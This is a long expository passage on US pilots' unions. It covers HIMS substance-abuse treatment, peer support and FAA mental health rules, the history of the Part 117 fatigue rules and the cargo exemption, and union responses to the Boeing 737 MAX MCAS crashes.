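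Patients' privacy was a good reason to withhold names, but it does not explain why ALPA would not run the analysis itself. ALPA acknowledged that its database was of limited use for advanced analysis. That may well be true, but if so, neither the union nor the FAA should be so confident about the results. The Mayo Clinic's *A Study to Evaluate Human Intervention Motivation*, a notice for a planned study, says there is virtually no research on how HIMS works or which factors lead to success.

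Even an accurate success rate would cover only the pilots who enter the program. HIMS treats about 1.5 percent of pilots, while its own unconfirmed estimate is that 8 to 12 percent have a substance use disorder. If those figures are right, it reaches between an eighth and a fifth of the pilots who need treatment. Based on research on the general population, the National Academies thought the rate of disorders might be as high as 13 to 15 percent. Pilots may have fewer problems than other adults because they face medical examinations and random tests, and some probably get treatment privately. But these estimates would have to be very wrong for HIMS to be reaching most of the pilots who need it.

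The regular medical examination identifies substance misuse in about 0.5 percent of pilots, while general screening typically finds it in more than 14 percent of people. Many pilots are presumably not telling the examiner the truth.

### Complaints of coercion and cost

A pilot can refuse HIMS but may lose their job and medical certificate as a result. This pressure probably helps some pilots stay sober, but it also makes it hard to challenge a mistaken diagnosis or an unnecessary requirement. The FAA defines substance abuse and dependence more broadly than psychiatrists define a substance use disorder, so a pilot can end up in treatment without a disorder that a psychiatrist would diagnose.

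The National Academies also criticized the program for emphasizing 30 days of residential treatment however severe the illness, and for recommending Alcoholics Anonymous over other support groups. A United pilot who objected to Alcoholics Anonymous on religious grounds complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The case settled for $305,000 in 2022, according to *Legal challenges to the Human Intervention Motivation Study*, a reference article.

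Treatment costs depend heavily on the employer. Pilots at large airlines with strong union contracts often get generous support, while pilots at smaller carriers may have to pay for evaluations and live on little income during medical leave. Private pilots have no airline or union to sponsor them. *The HIMS Program for Alcohol and Drug Dependent Pilots*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, calls the process time-consuming and expensive, and says it works especially badly for someone who has been sober for twenty years but cannot document it.

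In August 2026, Pilots for HIMS Reform petitioned the FAA for fixed monitoring periods, objective criteria for reducing supervision, and independent review of disputed medical decisions. The FAA agreed to consider the petition, but this does not commit it to changing any rule. In March, the Department of Transportation's inspector general had begun a separate audit of the FAA's oversight of HIMS. Independent review seems the most important of the group's requests, because the same few specialists often evaluate, treat and monitor a pilot.

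An employer can also misuse a medical referral. In 2016, Karlene Petitt, a Delta first officer, gave managers a long report on safety problems at the airline. Delta then sent her for a psychiatric evaluation under a procedure in the pilots' contract, and the doctor it had chosen diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic disagreed, and in 2020 a Labor Department judge ruled that Delta had retaliated against her. The procedure was separate from HIMS, but the case gives pilots a reason to distrust any medical program that involves their employer.

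### Professional standards committees

Some problems between pilots involve conduct rather than illness. Suppose a captain ridicules first officers who point out mistakes. Some will stop speaking up, and the captain will no longer have a second pilot reliably checking the work. A first officer who complains to the chief pilot may start a disciplinary case, then have to fly with the same captain for years because both would lose their seniority if they changed airlines.

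The first officer can call the union's professional standards committee instead. A volunteer line pilot usually hears each side separately and tries to get the two pilots to agree on how to work together. Managers sometimes refer complaints to the committee too. They normally learn only whether the committee has closed the case, and are not told what anyone said.

These committees have no power to punish. If the captain refuses to cooperate, the volunteer can stop trying, and the first officer is free to take the complaint to management. The committees generally turn away cases of drinking, serious rule violations and unlawful harassment, which belong with HIMS, the FAA or the company.

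The volunteers usually keep no lasting record of a case, so that nobody can later use it to discipline the pilot. This makes it easier to talk candidly, but a captain who has bullied ten first officers may look like a first offender to a new volunteer. A committee could reduce this risk by keeping a confidential count of complaints about each pilot and refusing to settle informally after the second or third. The first officer also needs to be free to go to management, since fellow union members may press a junior pilot to drop a complaint against a popular captain.

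### Peer support

After an accident or another frightening event, trained pilots from ALPA's Critical Incident Response Program contact the crew. They explain common reactions to stress, such as poor sleep, and help crew members find professional care if they need it. They try to avoid discussing what caused the accident, because investigators or a court might later ask what the crew told them. Talking to someone who has been through a similar event may be comforting, but clinical trials have generally found that a single debriefing session does not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder.

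Other programs deal with everyday troubles such as divorce, debt, grief or anxiety. In 2011 the Allied Pilots Association started one at American Airlines called Project Wingman, and ALPA has since set up similar programs at other airlines. A pilot calls or messages a trained volunteer, who listens and may suggest a counselor or a few weeks off. The volunteer is not a health professional, so the pilot does not have to list the conversation on the FAA's medical form.

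Volunteers promise not to tell the airline or the FAA what a pilot says, but they will break that promise if someone's life is in immediate danger. In many places, a court could also order a volunteer to testify. A pilot who goes on to see a psychiatrist must still report the visit, and one who receives a disqualifying diagnosis must stop flying even if no one else knows.

Confidentiality ends much earlier in HIMS. A pilot may be able to ask a union volunteer about the program in private, but a pilot who enters it must release all treatment records. The National Academies concluded that this requirement helps the program check that pilots comply but discourages them from coming forward. Releasing only the records relevant to fitness to fly would be a sensible compromise in most cases.

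### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, first officer Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit of a Germanwings Airbus A320 and flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Lubitz had suffered from severe depression years earlier, and he saw several doctors in the months before the crash. Two weeks before the crash, one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Lubitz hid this from the airline, and no doctor told the aviation authorities.

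French investigators thought he had kept quiet partly because he feared losing the right to fly and the income that came with it. They also found that Germany had no clear rules on when a doctor should break confidentiality to protect the public. They recommended clearer rules for doctors, ways to reduce the financial loss for pilots who become unfit to fly, and peer support groups.

A European Union regulation adopted in 2018 has required airlines since February 2021 to give their pilots access to a peer support program that does not punish those who use it. Airlines must also have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying passengers. Because the duty to provide support falls on the airline, pilots without a union have access too. In the United States, such programs are still voluntary.

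Peer support might not have stopped Lubitz, who was already seeing doctors and worked to hide how ill he was. The programs are better suited to pilots with milder problems who want help but are afraid to ask for it. There are far more of these pilots, and treating them early could keep some from becoming dangerous.

### Changes to US medical rules

The FAA had begun relaxing its mental health rules before the Germanwings crash. In 2010 it started to consider special issuance medical certificates for pilots taking any of four antidepressants. AOPA calls the crash a setback to this process. In 2016, after an advisory committee studied the subject, the FAA decided against routine psychological testing of pilots and encouraged airlines and unions to expand peer support.

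The issue returned in October 2023, when an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot riding in the cockpit of a passenger jet tried to shut down its engines. He later told police that he was having a nervous breakdown. The FAA set up another advisory committee, whose 24 recommendations in April 2024 included more peer support and a way for pilots to disclose mental health problems without punishment.

About 20 percent of pilots and controllers who report a mental health issue are initially disqualified, according to the committee's findings in Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026). Approval to fly while taking an antidepressant can take more than a year. The FAA emphasizes that it ultimately denies only about 0.1 percent of applicants who disclose health issues of any kind. But a pilot with a mortgage will worry about going a year without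 flying, even if the FAA eventually grants approval.

On July 29, 2026, the FAA gave medical examiners more authority to renew certificates for pilots with anxiety or depression (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*). The agency still makes the first decision, and an examiner must refer a pilot back to it if new symptoms appear. The FAA also stopped requiring a chief pilot's report for antidepressant applications, though it may still ask for one. This change was useful because a pilot may be more afraid of telling the boss than of telling the FAA. In October, the agency added an online tool that shows which medications are acceptable and how long a pilot must wait after taking them before flying (Ryan, 2026, *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions*).

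The House passed the Mental Health in Aviation Act in September 2025, and the Senate unanimously passed an amended version on September 24, 2026. The House must act again before the bill can go to the president. The Senate version would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules and would authorize up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train more examiners and reduce the backlog of cases, according to *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (Ryan, 2026). Within two years, the FAA would also have to carry out the advisory committee's recommendations or explain to Congress why it had rejected any of them.

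The Allied Pilots Association welcomed the Senate vote. Senator John Hoeven, a sponsor of the bill, mentioned the pilot shortage and complained that the FAA's delays kept people from working. Airlines need pilots and pilots need their pay, so both would have reason to support easier certification even if it did nothing for safety. The safety benefit depends on whether more pilots seek treatment, and the FAA should measure that as the rules change.

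### Earlier help or self-protection

The best argument for peer programs is that the official system finds few of the pilots who are probably ill. Someone who would lie to a medical examiner might talk to another pilot, especially one who has recovered from the same illness. In *Pilot Commentary* (Slone), the chairman of ALPA's HIMS group writes that many of its volunteers owe their lives and careers to programs like it. Their experience should make them persuasive, but it also makes them unlikely to be neutral judges of how well the program works.

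But the evidence that peers uncover problems earlier is mostly indirect. The National Academies collected responses, mostly from flight attendants, which suggested that many crew members may not know about HIMS or its counterpart for flight attendants until they have a serious disorder. The low number of pilots in HIMS also suggests that most who need it still stay away. The union also has reasons not to publish how many pilots relapse, since the figure could embarrass the profession and frighten passengers.

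The programs could publish totals without naming pilots, as NASA does with its safety reports. The National Academies recommended that HIMS at least record how many pilots contact it, how many it refers for treatment, what treatment they receive and how they do in the long run. The government owns the HIMS data, so the FAA could order an independent analysis without ALPA's agreement.

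## The campaign for rules on pilot fatigue

A healthy pilot can be unfit to fly after too little sleep or too long a day. US pilots' unions have wanted limits on working hours since the 1930s. For most of the next 80 years, the rules limited pilots' hours but took little account of when they slept. The FAA changed this for passenger airlines with Part 117, regulations that took effect in January 2014. By then, unions, airlines and the FAA had been arguing over drafts for more than twenty years.

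### What makes pilots tired

The FAA explained the science behind the new rule in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). Most people need about eight hours of sleep in every 24. The longer they have been awake, the more slowly they react and the worse they judge risks. A tired pilot who stays awake may still line up with the wrong runway or land without clearance.

The body's internal clock makes people sleepiest between about 2 and 6 a.m. and makes it harder to sleep during the day. A pilot who flies all night may therefore start the next night tired, even after having the whole day off.

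Lost sleep also builds up. A pilot who sleeps six hours a night for four nights has a sleep debt of eight hours. Recovery usually requires sleeping more than nine hours a night, including at least one full night at the normal time, but it doesn't require eight extra hours in total.

Long shifts add to the danger. The FAA cited research on shift work in which the risk of an accident in the twelfth hour was more than double the risk in the eighth. It also cited a 2003 study by Jeffrey Goode, which found that duty periods of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common among pilots in accidents as among pilots in general. Fatigue may not explain the whole difference, because bad weather and mechanical trouble can lengthen a shift and also cause an accident.

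### Why earlier attempts failed

Before 1983, the rules on flying time and rest had hardly changed in 30 years, and they were so complicated that the FAA had issued thousands of pages interpreting them. The agency had tried several times to rewrite them and failed. In *Flight Crewmember Duty Period Limitations, Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (1995), it attributed these failures to the rules' complexity and "the economic interests affected".

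In 1983 the FAA brought pilots, airlines and others together with a mediator for 16 days. They didn't agree on a complete proposal, but they narrowed their differences enough for the FAA to issue new rules for domestic flights in 1985. The old rules still applied to international and charter flights.

The hardest subject was reserve duty, in which pilots wait on call to replace sick colleagues or cover disrupted schedules. It is doubtful whether this waiting counts as rest if a pilot has to answer the phone at any hour and then fly. After receiving hundreds of letters about this, the FAA set up another committee in 1992. ALPA drafted its own regulation, and the FAA's file contains a copy that the union faxed on June 27, 1994. The committee disbanded that month without a consensus.

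The FAA went ahead with a proposal in December 1995. It would have limited two-pilot crews to a 14-hour duty day and given them 10 hours of rest, but it would have let them fly 10 hours a day instead of eight. ALPA and the Allied Pilots Association said the proposal would improve safety, but opposed the extra flying and wanted tighter limits on night work and on days with many landings. The airlines said the FAA had no safety data to justify the change, and attacked the reserve provisions as extremely costly.

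Another committee failed to agree on reserve duty in 1998, and the FAA turned to enforcing the existing rules. It did not withdraw its 1995 proposal until November 2009, in *Flight Crewmember Duty Period Limitations, Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements; Withdrawal* (2009). The airlines' opposition was probably the main reason the proposal failed, but the unions' mixed response can't have helped. The 14-hour maximum and the 10-hour rest reappear in Part 117, so pilots waited 18 years for protections that the FAA had proposed in 1995. The unions had a good reason to object, because a 14-hour day that starts at 3 a.m. is much more tiring than one that starts at 9 a.m.

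Meanwhile, accidents involving tired crews continued. The NTSB had made its first recommendation on fatigue in aviation in 1972 and had kept the subject on its list of most wanted improvements since 1990. In 2004 a Corporate Airlines turboprop hit trees short of the runway at Kirksville, Missouri, killing 13 people. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably contributed, because the pilots had slept too little, started early and flown several flights that day. The NTSB then asked the FAA for simpler rules that accounted for starting time and workload. In *Managing Fatigue in Air Transport Operations* (2010), Mark Rosekind, an NTSB member, listed Kirksville among five fatal airline accidents since 1997 in which investigators had cited fatigue.

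### Colgan Air Flight 3407

The last accident on Rosekind's list finally got Congress to act. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop from Newark was approaching Buffalo, New York, when it slowed too much and the control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain should have lowered the nose but raised it. The plane crashed, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

Neither pilot lived near Newark, where they were based. The captain had come from the Tampa area three days earlier and apparently spent the night before the crash in the airline's crew room. He logged into a company computer at 3:10 a.m. and had probably been awake for at least 15 hours when the plane crashed. The first officer had traveled overnight from Seattle on two cargo planes, then rested in the crew room. Such journeys were common at Colgan, where 93 of the 137 pilots based at Newark commuted, according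 to a presentation by the NTSB (2010).

The NTSB's accident report concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but that nobody could determine how much it contributed. Pilots who were not tired had made the same mistakes, and the captain had a history of failing flight tests. AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reported that board members disagreed about whether to call fatigue a contributing factor.

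The crash was weak evidence that pilots needed shorter working hours. Both pilots' schedules had complied with the rules, and the captain had had more than 21 hours off before reporting for duty, more than twice what Part 117 now requires. A bed near the airport would have helped him more than a shorter shift. But the investigation made the public aware of how regional airline pilots lived. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hearing Summary* describes how the Senate's aviation subcommittee spent the next year examining their training, fatigue, pay and commuting.

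The victims' relatives lobbied Congress for stricter rules. They planned to mark the first anniversary of the crash by walking the last miles of the flight's route, according to AVweb's *NTSB Blames Captain For Colgan Crash*. The relatives had an advantage over the unions because no airline could accuse them of wanting more jobs or better pay for pilots.

### From a committee to a law

In June 2009 the FAA set up a committee of unions, airlines and scientists, with ALPA as co-chair. The committee's charter, FAA (2009), gave it until September 1 to write a draft rule, and it reported on September 9. The FAA told the NTSB that it would publish a proposal in December, but did so nine months late.

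Congress set a firmer deadline in a law that the president signed on August 1, 2010. The law gave the FAA 180 days to publish a proposal and a year to issue a final rule. It required the agency to use "the best available scientific information" and to consider 12 factors, including time of day, number of landings and commuting. The FAA published its proposal on fatigue six weeks after the signing but did not issue the final rule until December 21, 2011. The same law led to the requirement that first officers normally have 1,500 hours of flying.

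ALPA says the committee's recommendations were the basis for the final rule. The recommendations combined science with bargaining and experience. Sleep specialists told the committee that the body's clock adjusts to a new time zone by about an hour a day. The committee's members unanimously rejected the idea that an American pilot would therefore need at least five days to adjust to British time. They thought 30 to 36 hours of rest could be enough. Some charter airlines asked for 30 hours, while ALPA and other unions wanted 36 hours of rest within the first 72 hours. The FAA chose 36 hours of rest or 72 hours in the new region. The rule is workable, but a pilot who meets it may still have a body clock set to home time.

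The proposal drew more than 8,000 comments. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that airlines resisted it, especially cargo and charter companies. Charter airlines, many of them small businesses, said that customers chose their departure times, often at short notice, and that they could not easily keep spare crews in remote places. The FAA answered that charter pilots get just as tired as other pilots, and it ended the 16-hour duty days that the old charter rules had allowed at any time of day. But it also scrapped a requirement to give charter pilots at least 16 hours of rest after they had flown for more than eight hours.

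Airlines in general won longer duty limits than the FAA had first proposed. The agency also dropped a requirement that actual duty periods match the schedule at least 95 percent of the time. This was a loss for pilots, because an airline can schedule a duty period within the legal limits but rarely finish it on time.

Pilots gained a flying time limit of nine hours instead of the proposed 10. Their minimum rest rose from nine hours to 10, but it now started when they finished work rather than when they reached the hotel. For a pilot with a half-hour ride to the hotel, the change added only half an hour of rest.

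### What Part 117 requires

The main limit is on the flight duty period, which runs from the time a pilot has to report for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. For an ordinary two-pilot crew, the maximum is between nine and 14 hours, depending on when the period starts and how many flights it includes. During that period, the pilots may fly for no more than eight hours if they report between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m., and nine hours otherwise. On long flights with three or four pilots, who take turns sleeping, the duty period can last up to 19 hours if the aircraft has proper bunks.

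If something unexpected happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline can together extend the period by up to two hours. An extension of more than 30 minutes can happen only once before the pilot's next long break, and the airline must report it to the FAA within 10 days.

Before each duty period, a pilot must have at least 10 hours of rest, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours free in any week. Their duty periods may total no more than 60 hours in a week and 190 hours in four weeks, and they may fly no more than 100 hours in four weeks and 1,000 hours in a year. The four-week limit allows more flying than Behncke's 85 hours a month, but the 1934 limit had no special provision for flying at 4 a.m.

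A pilot can normally work no more than three nights in a row during the hours when people are sleepiest. The limit rises to five if the airline gives the pilot at least two hours each night in a suitable place to sleep. A reserve pilot can be on short-notice call for no more than 14 hours.

The rule also makes pilots responsible for using their time off to sleep. Before each flight, they must state that they are fit for duty. If a pilot reports being too tired to fly safely, the airline must not let that pilot start or continue. This gives every pilot the power to stop work, but Part 117 doesn't cover pay for tired pilots, which depends on the airline's policies and the union's contract.

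An airline can exceed the limits if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that is at least as safe as the limits themselves. The airline must train its staff, collect reports of fatigue, monitor its crews and check the results. The exception makes sense for unusual routes where a longer flight might disturb sleep less than an extra stop. But the FAA has to examine the airline's evidence carefully, since an airline has a financial reason to underestimate fatigue. The NTSB supported such systems only as an addition to fixed limits.

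### An early start and a late-morning start

Suppose one two-pilot crew reports at 4:30 a.m. and another at 10 a.m., and all four pilots are used to local time.

| Report time | Maximum duty, two flights | Maximum duty, four flights | Maximum duty, six flights | Maximum flying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:30 a.m. | 10 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 a.m. | 14 hours | 13 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |

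With four flights, the early crew must finish by 2:30 p.m., while the other crew can work until 11 p.m. The early crew gets a shorter day because its pilots probably woke before 3 a.m. and would have had to fall asleep by 7 p.m. to get eight hours. With two more flights, either crew must finish an hour earlier, since takeoffs and landings are the most demanding parts of the job.

A weakness of the daily rest rule is that the time it guarantees for sleep may not fall at night. If the early crew in the example finishes work at 2:45 p.m., the 10-hour rest ends at 12:45 a.m., and the airline can have the pilots report again then. They would be limited to nine hours of duty, but they would have had to sleep in the late afternoon and evening.

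### Why the rule excludes cargo airlines

The FAA's 2010 proposal covered cargo pilots, but the final rule let cargo airlines decide whether to follow it. ALPA blames the White House budget office for the change. In AIN's *Pilots Say Cargo Lobby Influenced FAA Fatigue Rule* (2012), the unions complained that the cargo industry had more lobbying power than they did.

The FAA said it excluded cargo airlines because of cost. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs of major rules against their benefits. The FAA estimated that the passenger rule would cost $390 million over ten years and bring benefits of $376 million, or $716 million on more favorable assumptions. The main estimate fell slightly short even for passenger airlines, so the FAA relied on benefits it had not quantified to justify the rule. Covering cargo would have cost another $306 million. The FAA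 valued preventing one fatal cargo crash at only about $20 million to $33 million, depending on how many crew members were aboard.

Cargo airlines also argued that their pilots flew fewer hours than passenger pilots and that companies had spent millions on places for crews to sleep while workers sorted packages. Some airlines provided good rest facilities, but those that did not could keep using the old rules. The FAA expected cargo airlines to decide whether to adopt Part 117 through "collective bargaining and business decisions", so cargo pilots' protection against fatigue came to depend more on the strength of their union.

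The Independent Pilots Association at UPS went to court on December 22, 2011, the day after the FAA announced the rule. While preparing its defense, the FAA found errors in its cargo figures and asked the court to wait. After a first review in 2012, the agency kept the exemption for cargo. Robert Travis, the union's president, replied that Congress had not meant the agency to deal with fatigue "only if the price-is-right", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). The final analysis, announced in the Federal Register (2014), was even less favorable to the union, putting the cost of covering cargo at $452 million and the benefits at between $3 million and $10 million.

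The union argued that Congress had told the FAA to follow the science and had not mentioned costs. The FAA pointed out that the law also let it consider "any other matters" it thought appropriate. In March 2016 a federal appeals court sided with the agency in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The three judges found that it was reasonable for the FAA to consider costs and that its analysis was not arbitrary.

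The unions were right that pilots get just as tired flying cargo as flying passengers, and the NTSB agreed that science could not justify longer hours for some pilots than for others. But the FAA was comparing the damage from a crash, and a cargo plane carries far fewer people. A stronger objection to the FAA's reasoning is that a cargo plane crash can also kill people on the ground, as one did at Louisville in 2025, though crew fatigue did not cause that crash.

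In April 2012, members of Congress introduced the first Safe Skies Act, which would have ended the exemption, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots' union files brief against FAA over pilot rest ruling*. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the latest version in February 2026. ALPA's president said cargo flying had an elevated accident rate and often required difficult night schedules, according to the Office of Rep. John Garamendi's *Garamendi, Carbajal Leads Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Workplace Protections* (2026). The bill would give the government 30 days to extend the passenger rules to cargo and let it skip the usual public comments. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page *Safe Skies Act of 2026*.

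The cargo pilots' unions have no group like the Colgan families campaigning alongside them. A cargo plane crash often kills only two or three pilots, and Congress then hears mainly from a union that also bargains over pilots' working hours.

### Fatigue since 2014

It is hard to tell how much safer Part 117 has made passengers. After the Colgan crash, US passenger airlines had no disaster on the same scale until the collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025. But the rule took effect nearly five years into that period, and airlines were also changing their training and hiring.

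Research on fatigue is also limited. According to ALPA's *Strengthening Safety Culture Through Fatigue Management* (2025), the FAA's medical institute asked NASA to study short flights because the institute had little data on how airlines scheduled them. *Short-Haul Fatigue*, a summary of the project, says NASA's researchers began by holding 14 focus groups with 90 pilots from four large airlines. The pilots complained about overnight flights and about switching between early starts and late finishes. In *Perspectives on fatigue in short-haul flight operations from US pilots* (2023), Hilditch, Gregory and colleagues concluded that controlling fatigue on these trips might require more than the current rules. Focus groups can identify what tires pilots, but they can't show how often it happens.

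The researchers then studied pilots at work. ALPA's *NASA Study Highlights Short-Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (2026) reports that body clock disruption had only small effects, but that pilots performed worse and felt more tired after every type of trip. So the switching that pilots complained about may matter less than they think, and ordinary schedules may matter more. The study covered only pilots working under Part 117, so it can't show whether they were better off than before those rules.

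Airlines have also surveyed their pilots about fatigue. Delta did so partly to learn whether the problems were confined to particular fleets. Only about 7 to 13 percent of pilots in each fleet responded, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

Unions and airlines now cooperate more on fatigue than they did while the FAA was writing the rule. ALPA's *A Decade of FAR Part 117* (2024) describes a joint seminar that ALPA and Airlines for America, the large airlines' trade association, held in 2024 to review the rule's first ten years. The two organizations could also press the FAA to publish how often each airline extends its duty periods. Airlines already have to report every extension of more than 30 minutes, and frequent extensions would suggest that an airline's schedules are unrealistic.

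## Pilots' unions and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots' unions knew about fatigue from their members' experience, but they did not know about the automatic system that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

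### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a version of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted farther forward. FAA rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the nose rises toward a stall, and at steep angles the MAX's column did not resist enough. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it should never activate on a normal flight, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

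A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but the original MCAS relied on only one of them. If that vane falsely signaled a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any automatic nose-down command, but the MAX disabled this feature while MCAS was operating.

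The crew could cut electric power to the stabilizer with two switches, but then they had to move it by hand with a wheel. On the Ethiopian flight, the stabilizer was so far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that the wheel was very hard to turn.

In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A congressional committee chairman displayed the email at a hearing four years later, after both crashes (WBUR, 2019).

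### How the FAA approved it

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. By the end of the MAX project, the FAA had let Boeing approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Delegation uses the people who know the design best, but their careers depend on a company that wants to finish on time.

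A separate FAA group sets pilots' training requirements. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator sessions on the MAX, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the group imposed one. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the group to leave MCAS out of the manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed maneuvers, although Boeing was extending it to lower speeds and making it more powerful. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year.

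The NTSB invites unions to join accident investigations, but unions have no comparable role in aircraft certification. ALPA's aircraft design volunteers could comment only on systems they had heard of. The British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) later told the FAA that ordinary airline pilots should take part in certification. The FAA replied that operational pilots already did, citing its own test pilots and inspectors and manufacturers' consultations with their customers. But those customers are airlines, so a manufacturer can consult them without hearing from a union.

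### After the first crash

Pilots learned about MCAS in the weeks after the Lion Air crash, and the unions at American and Southwest protested that Boeing had kept it from them. On November 27, 2018, Boeing officials met American's pilots at the Fort Worth headquarters of their union, the Allied Pilots Association. The union secretly recorded the meeting (Wood, 2019, *Boeing Forced to Answer 737 MAX Criticism From Pilots, Congress*).

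"We're the last line of defense to being in that smoking hole," one pilot said on the recording, which CBS News obtained. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, answered that nobody had yet concluded that MCAS was the sole cause of the crash. A Boeing official said new software might be ready in as little as six weeks (CNN, 2019), and TIME quoted an official as saying that the company didn't want to "rush and do a crappy job". Taking care over the software was reasonable, but it did not justify leaving pilots without simulator training in the meantime.

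In public, the Allied Pilots Association was much friendlier. Its spokesman, Dennis Tajer, called the meeting "productive" and said Boeing had listened (Intelligent Aerospace, 2018, *Air Lion aftermath*). But the union was still worried. On February 26, 2019, 12 days before the second crash, it asked the FAA for records about the MAX manual and its correspondence with American, according to a Dallas Morning News article copied in the forum thread *Recording of Boeing officials and Allied Pilots Association (union) meeting Surfaces*.

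The union did not release the recording until May. If it had done so in December, it could have lost its access to Boeing just as the company was changing the software. But passengers and foreign regulators would have learned that American's pilots were much less satisfied than their spokesman had suggested.

The FAA also had information that the unions lacked. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

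### After the second crash

On March 11, the day after the Ethiopian crash, ALPA (2019) warned against speculating about the cause. The Allied Pilots Association said it "remains confident" in the MAX and in its members' ability to fly it safely (World Airline News, 2019, *Allied Pilots Association remains confident in the Boeing 737-8 MAX 8*). Jon Weaks, president of the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association (SWAPA), wrote that media, political and public interest was at times "in a near frenzy" (World Airline News, 2019, *SWAPA’s position on the Boeing 737-8 MAX 8*).

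American's pilots backed the plane, unlike the airline's flight attendants and mechanics, according to *US pilots confident in the Boeing 737 Max planes* (2019). The Transport Workers Union, which represents mechanics at American and flight attendants at Southwest, asked for a grounding. China and the European Union had already grounded the MAX when the FAA did so on March 13. ALPA then announced that it supported the decision in *Boeing 737 MAX Update* (ALPA, 2019).

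The flight attendants and mechanics knew less than the pilots about flying the MAX, but they gave better advice about whether to ground the plane. The pilots' unions had a good reason to wait, since nobody had yet read the flight recorders, but an aircraft can be grounded before anyone knows why it crashed. Two nearly new planes of the same model had crashed shortly after takeoff within five months, and the pilots' unions knew that Boeing had not delivered the software it had promised.

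A grounding would also reduce pilots' flying time and pay. There is no good evidence that this influenced the unions' statements, and professional pride may explain them just as well. The Allied Pilots Association had based its confidence on its members' "training and experience". In June its president, Daniel Carey, told Congress that it was "presumptuous and not supported by fact" to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes (Carey, 2019, *Hearing of the House Subcommittee on Aviation*). He added, correctly, that no US airline had a MAX simulator, though Ethiopian Airlines did. But US airlines had not had one in March either.

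### Testimony and technical comments

The unions were more useful after the MAX was grounded. Within two weeks of the crash, American's pilots were preparing to test the new software in Boeing's simulators (Rucinski, 2019, *American Airlines pilots expect to test 737 MAX software fix*). Reuters reported that their union told the FAA in April that Boeing's draft training did not go far enough. Carey testified that many of Boeing's software changes were ones his pilots had demanded at the November meeting. He also asked whether the FAA was independent enough of manufacturers to check their work rigorously.

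ALPA took a milder position. It told Congress in its July testimony, *State of Aviation Safety* (ALPA, 2019), that airline safety "remains sound" and that it was "fully informed and involved" in returning the MAX to service. It then moved on to other subjects, including the experience required of first officers and the number of pilots in the cockpit. ALPA had less at stake in the MAX than the independent unions. When the FAA grounded the aircraft, Southwest had 34 and American had 24, while United, the main US operator with ALPA pilots, had 14.

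The FAA proposed its fix in August 2020. The new software compares the readings from both vanes and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for the pilot to control the nose with the column alone. This time the FAA handled all approvals of the MCAS changes itself, according to AVweb.

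The FAA received about 230 comments, and the pilots' unions disagreed about how much more it should do. ALPA supported the design changes and suggested fairly small adjustments, while BALPA thought the FAA should have certified the MAX as a new design (AviationPros, *Union for FAA's Safety Engineers Urges More Changes to Boeing 737 Max*). SWAPA called the training and emergency checklists "clunky at best", according to American Machinist.

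The FAA turned down most of the unions' requests:

- BALPA wanted a third source of angle data, so that the computers could identify a faulty vane and ignore it. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely with MCAS switched off.
- SWAPA wanted fewer steps for pilots to memorize for a runaway stabilizer. The FAA said the suggested version combined several actions in each step, which would make pilots more likely to miss one.
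- ALPA, BALPA and the Allied Pilots Association worried about the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. The FAA measured the strength of men and women of different sizes, tested the wheel in flight and found the force acceptable.
- The same three unions wanted crews to be able to silence a false stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA thought that reaching for the breaker would distract pilots and that they might pull the wrong one.

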